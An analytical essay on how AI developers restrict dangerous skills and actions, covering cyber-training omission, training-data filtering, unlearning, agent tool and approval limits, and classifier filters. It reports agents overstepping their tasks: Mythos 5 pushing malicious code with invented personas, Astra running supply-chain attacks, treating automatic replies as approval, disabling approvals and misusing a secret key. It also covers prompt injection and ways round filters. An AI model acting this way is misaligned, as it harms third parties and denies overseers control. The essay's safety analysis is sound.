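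The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more informative. Programming skill rose while two of the cyber scores stayed flat, which is what a successful reduction would look like. But these tests could hardly have shown much else. Opus 4.6 was already near the top of Cybench, and it so rarely produced a full Firefox exploit that there was almost nothing to reduce. The partial Firefox score had room to move in either direction, and it doubled. (Anthropic later reported 35.2% for Opus 4.7 on that measure, which is still a clear rise.)

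Opus 4.8 scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's index of general capability (155.5 against 154.1), but its cyber scores rose by more than that difference would suggest. CyberGym went from 73.1% to 78.8%, and full Firefox exploits from 1.2% to 8.8%. This could mean that the reduction had been holding Opus 4.7 back and that Anthropic had stopped applying it. However, the two models were roughly level on another Anthropic test, in which models search open-source projects for new flaws. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without the reduction. Judging by the published scores, the reduction may have slowed the growth of the skill, but it did not remove a skill that Opus 4.7's predecessor had.

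### Claude Opus 5

After a model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer has it practise tasks, such as repairing software, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Such a model still learns about hacking from its training text but gets no deliberate practice at it.

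Opus 5 was a commercial success by the usual measures. It costs half as much as Fable 5 and came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a programming test. In the earlier pricing example, selling a limited agent earned more than selling a full one only if ordinary customers lost less than about 11% of the full agent's value. A benchmark score doesn't measure willingness to pay, but a difference this small suggests that most customers gave up very little.

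Anthropic measured the cyber skills of Opus 5 with the filters off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, a model must find a flaw in fully updated open-source software without hints and then exploit it. The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several dependent stages. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Anthropic describes it as substantially behind at exploiting them, citing OSS-Fuzz, where the gap is widest. The gap is smaller on ExploitBench, where Opus 5 produced three-quarters as many full exploits as Mythos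 5.

Although Opus 5 was not deliberately trained in exploitation, it closed between about a third and three-quarters of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, depending on the exploitation test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 perform similarly on much ordinary work, so Opus 5 seems to lack something specific to exploitation. The omitted training is a plausible cause, but the two models differ in other ways that could also explain the remaining gap.

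The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller difference when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks. It concluded that the model "performed similarly" to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On one network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. On a second, better-protected network, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

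The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's tests mostly require a model to write an exploit for a difficult piece of software. The institute's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which are common in real companies. To take advantage of these weaknesses, an attacker needs patience and organisation more than original exploits. The simulations had no human defenders and the agent started inside the network, so success there does not mean that Opus 5 could break into a well-run company. But Opus 5's lack of skill at writing exploits does little to protect a small business with poor security.

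### What the lighter filters allowed

Anthropic expected the cyber filters on Opus 5 to step in about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. According to the system card, the two models have the same safeguards, except that every Opus 5 customer may search source code for flaws. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from allowing this one kind of work, at which Opus 5 almost equals Mythos 5, rather than from reduced ability. The filters still block exploit writing, where Opus 5 is weaker.

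Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for flaws because, by its reasoning, the people who do this are mostly defenders. Programmers have the source of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled program, the version that a computer runs. Opus 5's filters still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. Mowshowitz observes in his review of the Opus 5 system card that this favours companies that share only compiled programs. Open-source software lacks this protection, since an attacker can read its source as easily as a defender can.

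The model's weakness at exploiting flaws probably made the permission easier to grant, because a list of flaws is less useful to a criminal if the agent that found them often cannot use them to break in. But Anthropic could have allowed source-code searches on Fable 5 for the same stated reason, so the 85% reflects a decision about which requests to permit as well as a difference in skill.

The advantage lasted two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Anthropic, it was the first Opus model to launch with a similar class of safeguards to Fable 5.1's in cybersecurity and biology.

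### Why skill at attack follows skill at programming

Engineers who repair a flaw in a program and attackers who exploit it both have to work out how unexpected input makes the program misbehave. Turning the flaw into an exploit takes further steps, but these also draw on abilities that software companies pay for, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing an idea, finding out why it failed and keeping track of a long task. An AI developer can choose not to train a model to carry out attacks, but the model still needs these abilities to be a viable product.

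The UK AI Security Institute came to a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on the institute's cyber tests. According to The Decoder, the institute believes that skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Anthropic explains Opus 5's improvement the same way.

Another test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can turn 869 known flaws into working exploits. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each attempt had two hours, but Mowshowitz notes that it fell behind when each had six. This suggests that Opus 5 was weaker partly because it was less able to make good use of extra time. Developers are working hard to improve this ability because customers want agents that can do long tasks unsupervised.

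A model can remain weaker than the strongest one and still become more dangerous with each generation, because an attacker's chances depend on how good the available agent is against real software. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. But Opus 5, which had no cyber training, has roughly caught up on one demanding test with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too risky for general sale in April. Mythos Preview reached an average of 9.9 of the 16 intermediate goals in ExploitBench, and in July Opus 5 reached 10.1, though the number of trials differed. Mythos Preview was still better at full Firefox exploits, at 70.8% to 52.4%. By July, Anthropic needed filters for Opus 5 that resembled Fable 5's.

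Leaving out practice in a dangerous field seems to delay a model's skill in that field, but only for a fairly short time while general ability is rising this fast. For a longer delay, a developer would have to hold back the model's programming skill itself, and would lose most of the revenue.

### Filtering the training text

If dangerous skill depends on particular facts, a developer can try to keep those facts out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the best public test of this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the models that leading developers sell.

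The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for a list of suspect terms, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model read each remaining document and decided whether it was about the dangerous subject. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

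The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is not itself dangerous but is associated with knowledge that is. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right. But always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the team removed questions that models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

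O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on the filtered data for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, and found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The removal also withstood further training unusually well. Earlier methods of making a model resist tampering typically failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of biology text. That is more than ten times as much text as the best methods applied after training could withstand. It is also less than 0.1% of the text the models originally learned from, so a determined group with more data might still be able to restore the knowledge.

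This durability matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, durability matters mainly if someone steals the weights.

Filtering has a serious weakness in an agent, however, because agents can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, it answered well despite never having learned the facts. The team points out that someone who can give an agent a search tool could also search without it, so the agent may add little. That argument is reasonable when the person lacks a single fact, but less convincing when an agent can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan, which few people could do themselves.

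A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it, and this weakness could be useful to a developer that sells access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could connect the model to a database of that knowledge, but only for trusted customers. The developer would then maintain only one model and could withdraw a customer's access to the dangerous material at any time. A vaccine company would pay for the database, while someone who stole an ordinary account would not get it. The arrangement would still fail if an attacker could supply similar material.

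Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training. If a developer removes too little, or discovers a year later that a different subject is dangerous, it has to train the model again to correct the mistake. By August 2025, several leading developers had said they filter their training text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result.

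### Removing knowledge afterwards

A developer can avoid that difficulty by training the full model first and suppressing the dangerous knowledge later, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the strongest unlearning methods, circuit breaking. In circuit breaking, the developer runs the model on harmful and harmless texts and adjusts it to scramble its internal activity on the harmful ones while preserving that activity on the rest. This takes far less computing than training a new model, and the developer can apply it to an existing one.

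When nobody had tampered with the model, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. Both methods had similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking also prevented the model from using dangerous facts included in its prompt, which filtering could not do.

The difference appeared when the team trained the models further. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the new text came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with biological weapons. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject did not change. A customer who only wanted to adapt a circuit-broken model to his own work could therefore remove its protection by accident.

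This is likely because unlearning often hides knowledge instead of erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who found that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which a little more training can remove. Stronger methods tend to damage the model. One that trains a model to resist tampering left it less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, and still did not hold up well against further training.

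Two other ideas have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues trained a new model on the output of another, using filtered material, so that it would learn the useful abilities but not the unwanted ones. The unwanted abilities stayed suppressed, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the models had at most 500 million parameters and the tests ran for at most 500 steps. O'Brien's team tried teaching its models false facts about biological threats. This was no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false text about biology taught them to recognise what an answer should look like.

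Unlearning is more useful for licensed access than these results suggest, because customers who never hold the weights can train the model further only if the developer allows it. OpenAI's decision to close self-serve fine-tuning removes one way customers could have reversed unlearning. But the protection depends on keeping the weights secure.

Models that combined data filtering with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one of the two. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the missing facts.

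### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filtering removes dangerous knowledge for every customer, while unlearning may leave it in the model. A third approach is to control where in the network the knowledge goes during training. In one version, gradient routing, the developer labels the dangerous documents and reserves part of the network for them. Training adjusts a model's weights a little after each batch of text, but the developer lets the labelled documents change only the reserved part. After training, the developer deletes that part.

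With this method, a company could produce both a full and a limited agent to sell from a single training run. It could keep the reserved part of the model in place for vetted biologists and delete it for everyone else. It would still have to guard the full version against theft.

The method depends on labels, as filtering does, so the rest of the network can still learn from a dangerous document that nobody labeled. The developer must also be able to identify which documents contain the dangerous skill. This is conceivable for facts about pathogens but much harder for cyberattacks, because a model learns the relevant skill from millions of ordinary programs and bug reports. If the developer sent all of those to the reserved part, deleting that part would remove the model's useful programming ability as well as the dangerous skill.

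### How separable biology is

These methods look better suited to biology than to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model can lack knowledge of a dangerous part of biology without getting measurably worse at unrelated work. No one has shown a comparable result for hacking in the commercial models, which got better at it despite Anthropic's efforts.

The finding of no loss covers only fields other than biology. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, and a rule that discards any document with two suspect terms will remove a good deal of ordinary medicine that a hospital or drug company might want the model to know. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, so it does not measure whether an agent can plan a laboratory project, interpret a failed experiment or correct a user's mistakes.

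Those broader abilities seem to grow with general skill. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on every one of Anthropic's life-science tests, including by 10.2 percentage points in organic chemistry and 7.7 in predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. On Anthropic's automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model for dangerous work, especially in long research projects that an agent carries out alone. But the ability to carry out long projects is a general one, and it is one of the main things Anthropic sells.

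Anthropic distinguishes two dangers in this field: a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, or it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design a new one. Filtering should reduce the first danger more, since a novice lacks facts and may not know which papers to look for. A well-funded team can find the papers and give them to the agent. The team still lacks expert judgement, and filtering biology texts won't keep a model from getting better at reasoning.

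## Limiting what an agent may do on its own

A developer can also restrict the agent built around a model without changing the model itself. Even a model with the skills to empty a bank account cannot do so if the program around it has no connection to a bank. The developer can change such a restriction in minutes, for one customer or for all, whereas adding or removing a skill takes more training.

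However, these restrictions are part of the product rather than the model. The developer can enforce them in its own app, but a business that buys access through an API usually writes the program that calls the model and can leave them out. The developer then controls only what happens on its own servers, such as how many requests it answers.

### What a developer can restrict

An agent without tools for changing things can't delete a database or send an email, though it can still mislead its user. It is also less useful to an outsider who plants instructions on a web page, because it has few ways to carry them out. But the customer's employees have to do the last step of the work themselves, such as issuing a refund that the agent drafted.

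Customers seem to want that last step. Tools that change something made up only 36% of the public tools that Stein studied but about 65% of downloads. The comparison is rough, because publishers bundle tools into packages and Stein counted each download of a package as one use of every tool in it.

Restricting an agent's tools achieves less if one of them is a browser. If the developer removes the payment tool but leaves a browser that is logged in to the customer's bank, the agent can still pay. General tools like browsers and code runners grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in the 16 months that Stein studied. The use and risk of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency are obvious, but a browser may download a necessary file or malware, so someone has to review what the agent does with the browser.

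A developer can also limit how long an agent runs or how many steps it takes, so that a person checks the work before an error spreads. In a survey cited by Stein, 68% of those who had deployed agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The limit also hampers attackers, since a break-in usually takes many dependent steps. But it rules out long unsupervised tasks, which are much of what customers want. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a tight limit makes an agent less capable of both legitimate and criminal work. An attacker can partly get around the limit by having each run leave notes for the next.

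A spending limit caps the loss from a mistake or fraud, though it doesn't make either less likely. It adds little work for the customer if most payments are small, because an employee has to handle only the large ones. The limit is especially useful where payments are hard to reverse. Stein counted 47 packages with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, and saw a trend towards payments in cryptocurrency, which are harder to get back. A developer can also cap how much computing one account may buy. This makes it harder for a criminal to run a thousand agents at once, but it turns away some of the largest honest customers.

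Developers can also make an agent wait for a person's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often agents made unauthorised transactions in simulated office work, with and without written instructions on when to ask for approval.

| Model | Without the approval rule | With the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
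| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made these tasks deliberately confusing, so the rates are much higher than an ordinary customer should expect. The rule prevented most of the unauthorised transactions by the three older models. Sol with the rule did about as well as the much newer Astra without it. The rule helped Astra less, and did not reduce how often Astra leaked data (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it).

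A rule telling an agent to get approval for certain purchases is only text that the model reads, and the model can misjudge whether a purchase needs approval. A bank that releases money only after an employee enters a code does not depend on that judgement. An agent may also be able to change its own settings. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would check and repair code every hour. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval of individual actions. A developer therefore has to put the approval step where the agent cannot change it.

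The strictest option is to sell a system that only answers questions. It can't take unwanted actions, but the customer has to do all the work that follows from its advice. A criminal could still get advice from it but would have to carry out each step himself. That would hinder frauds that are profitable only when one person can run hundreds of them at once, but it would do much less to hinder a single break-in.

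### A bookkeeping agent

Suppose a firm receives 300 invoices a month and has $250,000 in its bank account. An employee who costs $40 an hour takes six minutes to read each invoice, match it to an order and enter it in the accounts, then two minutes to check and send the payment. Each month, recording the invoices takes 30 hours and paying them takes 10. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with real ones.

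A developer could sell the firm an agent that records invoices and prepares payments but can't send them, or one that can send any payment. A third version could send payments of up to $500, with a limit of $8,000 a week that the bank enforces. If 240 of the invoices are small enough for this agent to pay, the employee spends two hours a month on the other 60 and perhaps one hour checking what the agent has paid each week.

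| What the agent may do | Hours saved a month | Most it can send before anyone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare payments only | 30 | $0 |
| Send small payments | 37 | $8,000 |
| Send any payment | 40 | $250,000 |

Letting an agent send any payment, rather than only prepare payments, saves ten more hours a month, which is worth $400. That pays off only if the chance of the worst case, losing the whole account, is below 0.16% a month, or about once in 52 years. Letting the agent send only small payments is worth $280 a month and pays off if the chance of losing $8,000 is below 3.5% a month.

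Allowing only small payments therefore gives the firm most of the extra benefit for a small part of the extra risk. Moving from small payments to unlimited ones saves three more hours a month, worth $120, and exposes another $242,000 to loss. If the chance of a total loss is the same for both versions, the change is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.05% a month, or once in 168 years.

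OpenAI's results don't show that chance, because its tests were much harder than ordinary bookkeeping. But a bookkeeping agent reads documents from strangers, and any of them could contain hidden instructions to pay a thief. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 such attacks on agents doing various kinds of computer work. OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts at a task succeeded at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A fraudster can send a new invoice every week, so the chance of success over many attempts matters more here than the chance for one.

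The cheapest version still carries risk, despite the $0 in the table. The agent could copy a thief's account number into a supplier's record, and the employee could then approve the payment. The firm's protection is the two minutes the employee spends on each payment. If she approves the whole list at a glance, she saves nearly ten more hours a month, but the firm effectively has an agent that can send any payment.

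Withholding the power to pay also does little to stop a customer who is himself a fraudster, because he can send money from his own accounts. He is more likely to want the agent to write convincing false invoices, which any of the three versions could probably do unless something else stopped them.

### Agents that exceeded their task

In the bookkeeping example, the agent might make a mistake or fall for a trick. In the summer of 2026, AISI found agents going well beyond their tasks even though nobody had tricked them and their users meant no harm.

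AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off so that it could measure the models' full ability. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

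In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, which implies that it took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. He refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

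AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the information they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI had thought that models trained to behave well would not need such instructions.

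AISI then tested this behaviour with other models simulating the internet, so the agent could not reach any real system. The agent had a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The cyber classifiers were again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI tested that model less.

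Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to attack outside targets. OpenAI's system card reports a count separate from AISI's for this kind of test. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even 0.4% would be a serious problem for an agent that runs thousands of times a day, though ordinary customers rarely set tasks like this and would have the classifiers on.

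Asking for approval worked less well. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An approval step is therefore reliable only if the program stops the agent until a real person has answered.

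These results seem to contradict OpenAI's, which show Astra respecting limits better than Sol. In one test, after a second model blocked the agent's command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the agent could cheat on a very hard hacking problem by attacking a nearby system outside its task. Sol launched a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

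Skill may explain part of the difference. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, while OpenAI's tests count attempts, so a more capable model will score higher on AISI's measure even if it starts no more attacks. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unauthorised activities more often in general, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The tests also set up different situations. A blocked command clearly signals a limit to the agent, while an internet connection left on by accident does not.

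Astra may also have detected that the test was a simulation. It often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure would be weak evidence of what it would do for a customer. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results. But the July incident took place on the real internet, and OpenAI notes that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

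A company that sells agents can most easily limit them by restricting their network access. If AISI had let its agents download approved tools and reach nothing else, none of the 19 actions would have been possible. AISI is now building such controls, along with monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. But such a narrow connection won't work for customers whose agents research suppliers or book travel, because those agents need to reach sites that nobody listed in advance.

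### The case for systems that do not act

Some researchers think that developers should avoid building general agents at all. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, argued that customers can get everything they need from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job. One service might design a part, another might test the design, and a person would decide whether to build it.

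Drexler's argument depends on three premises. People want particular tasks done, and most tasks have a natural end. A set of services that includes developing new services can eventually cover any task, so nobody needs one agent that can do everything. And a system optimised to finish a limited job with limited time and computing has no reason to pursue anything beyond that job.

The market has not developed quite as Drexler hoped. Developers found that one general model does many jobs better than a separate model for each, so a typical AI service today is a general model with particular instructions and tools, limited by the surrounding program rather than by the model itself. AISI's incident also gives some reason to doubt the third premise, because Mythos 5 tried to deceive strangers to finish a limited job, finding one piece of data in one network. Drexler's defenders could fairly reply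 that AISI limited the agents' goal but not their means, since they had an open internet connection.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, separates three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent about proteins, but it does nothing else and doesn't act on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that have all three properties to a high degree, because people can't control them reliably or compete with them.

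He also assumes that systems with only one or two of the properties can provide most of the benefits. He therefore proposes the strictest legal liability for developers of systems that combine all three, and lighter rules for systems clearly weak in at least one. This would give developers a financial reason to limit at least one property and let them choose which.

Autonomy is the easiest of the three for a developer to leave out, but also the easiest for a customer to add back. A general, intelligent model that only answers questions becomes an agent once a customer writes a short program that carries out its suggestions and reports the results to it. A developer that sells such a model as a tool through an API therefore can't be sure that it remains one.

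Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) describes the system as one that would explain the world but never act to please people.

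Bengio and his co-authors think today's training methods give models goals, because models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for succeeding at tasks. They propose a "Scientist AI" trained only to estimate what is true, which they expect would not acquire a reason to deceive anyone. They also think it would be useful enough to speed up science. Since they expect other developers to keep building agents, they want it to supervise those agents too. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the surrounding program would block the action if that probability was too high.

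A Scientist AI would do much more to prevent unwanted actions by an AI than to prevent misuse by people. An honest and accurate answer about how a virus spreads helps a terrorist as much as a doctor, so a developer that sold a Scientist AI would still need other safeguards. The commercial case is better for using it to supervise other agents, because customers could keep their agents and lose only the actions it blocked, including some harmless ones when it overestimated the danger.

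### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known objection to all these proposals predates them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. His economic argument is that people are slow and expensive, so if an AI's advice is usually right, a company that waits for a person to carry it out will fall behind a competitor that lets the AI do it.

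Gwern's other premise is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, while a system that can't choose has to learn from whatever people give it. He therefore expected agents to become better than tools even at answering questions, which is what tools were meant to do.

Much of what has happened since supports him. Developers now have their leading models practise tasks during training, and many chatbots search the web or run code before they answer. Stein found that, among tools published by registered companies, the share of downloads that went to tools that change something rose from 21% to 71%. In September 2026 OpenAI added a description of "dots" to its system card. These are agents based on Astra that it describes as always on.

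But the two premises have different implications for what a developer sells. A model gains from practice during training, so the developer can let it practise in the laboratory and then sell a version that only answers questions. That version may keep some unwanted habits from the practice, such as persisting when it should stop, but it doesn't need the power to act for every customer to keep its skill.

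The economic premise depends on how much value an agent adds by acting on its own. In the bookkeeping example, the agent that couldn't pay anyone still saved 30 of the 40 hours. A competitor's fully autonomous agent would save ten more, but a firm worried about letting an agent spend its money might reasonably decline it. In software development, where an agent may run its tests hundreds of times, having a person carry out each step would remove most of the benefit. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest where actions are frequent and easy to undo, and unwanted actions usually do the least harm there too.

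Another objection is that harmless tasks can require dangerous abilities. In a simulation, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the service's settings, found a secret key and used it without the user's permission to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. But an engineer investigating the same fault might well need to read those settings, so a developer that permits the harmless task also gives the agent access to the key.

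OpenAI's monitor flagged only 34 of the tasks, or 0.063%, as this serious or worse. A developer can reduce the danger further by restricting what the agent can access rather than what it may work on. For example, the developer could show the agent a copy of the settings with the keys removed, or give it a key that opens only one system and expires within an hour. Someone has to set this up for each customer's systems, and the agent will sometimes fail at a task because it can't see what it needs.

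### Capping agency by law

A developer that sells AI without the ability to act may lose customers to its competitors, but a legal limit could apply to every developer. Boddy and Joseph of Harvard University propose measuring how agentic a system is and limiting how agentic it may be. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system sticks to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail.

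They would measure these inside the model. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, *h*, to the next. Researchers could show the model many examples of high and low persistence and find the direction, *v*, in which the numbers differ between the two. To adjust the model's persistence, the program would replace *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the size and direction of the change. A second measurement would show the result, and the program would change *α* until that measurement reached a chosen target between −1 and 1. A user could therefore raise or lower the model's persistence.

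Chen and colleagues have used this method to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Boddy and Joseph expect it to work for agency too, but present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. If it works, regulators could require tests before sale, set stricter limits on agency in sensitive industries, and set a maximum for all developers.

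The plan depends on agency being separable from intelligence, which is doubtful for persistence. A model that gives up easily will be bad at long tasks, however much it knows. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure could be made reliable by giving them little independence but high persistence. AISI's incident is a reason to be careful with that combination. The first cause AISI lists is the agent's persistent pursuit of its goal, which led it to deceive people without being told to. Low independence might have made the agent stop and ask, but only if the setting worked better than Astra's habit of asking and then going ahead.

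A ceiling also requires inspectors to examine the model while it runs on the developer's servers. They could not inspect an open-weight model running on a customer's computer, and the customer could remove the adjustment.

Boddy and Joseph's other proposal, insurance that costs more for more agentic systems, could start without any of this technology. An insurer can already check whether an agent has a spending limit and whether the bank requires a code from an employee. It could charge the firm in the bookkeeping example more for the agent that can send any payment. If the difference came to more than $120 a month, the firm would do better with the agent that sends only small payments.

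## Selling the full model behind filters, and whether the filters hold

Removing a skill or a tool from an agent also deprives honest customers of it. A developer can instead sell the full model and try to block harmful requests as they arrive. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, which was the most capable model the company had tested on cyber tasks. A customer who got past all of Fable 5's filters would in effect be using Mythos 5.

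### The path of a dangerous request

If a customer asks Fable 5 to turn a known browser flaw into a program that takes over other people's computers, the first safeguard is the model's training to refuse. In a test without any filters, Mythos 5 avoided giving harmful help on 97.1% of harmful prompts in seven languages, and it wrongly refused 0.03% of harmless prompts on similarly sensitive subjects. But each prompt was a single request, and someone using a jailbreak rarely asks so plainly.

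The developer therefore adds classifiers, which don't depend on the model's judgement. One classifier can check the request before the model answers, which avoids spending compute on an answer that would be blocked. Another can check the answer before the customer sees it, which helps when an innocent-looking request produces a dangerous answer.

Fable 5's cyber filter works in two stages. A small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers inside the model as it works. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained for this job, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated systems, giving extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

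After a block in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the customer which model replied. Businesses that use the API get an error message with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback model. A weaker answer is a nuisance to someone chatting, but an error can end a job that an agent has been working on unattended for hours if its programmer didn't plan for one.

The last layer deals with accounts instead of single requests. A developer can review an account's past traffic, find patterns that no single request would show, and ban the customer. Without bans, an attacker whose request is blocked can try again without consequence. The developer can also apply stricter rules to a suspicious customer instead of banning them. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

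Fable 5's filters also cover biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers, and work on building leading AI models. Anthropic says it added the last of these because it worries about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already forbid competitors from using Claude for this work, and the filter also protects the company from them, so its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

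None of these layers would stop someone who stole the weights. Anthropic thinks a well-funded state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biology skills. It judges the resulting risk of a catastrophe with a new kind of weapon to be low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

### Missed attacks and false positives

Almost everyone who sends a request is honest, so even an accurate classifier blocks more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block about 100 honest ones and, on average, 0.95 malicious ones, or about 105 honest requests for each malicious one.

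The developer can make the classifier stricter or more lenient. The other two settings below are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Honest requests blocked | Honest requests blocked per malicious one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.01% | 12.5 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 105 |
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 1,010 |

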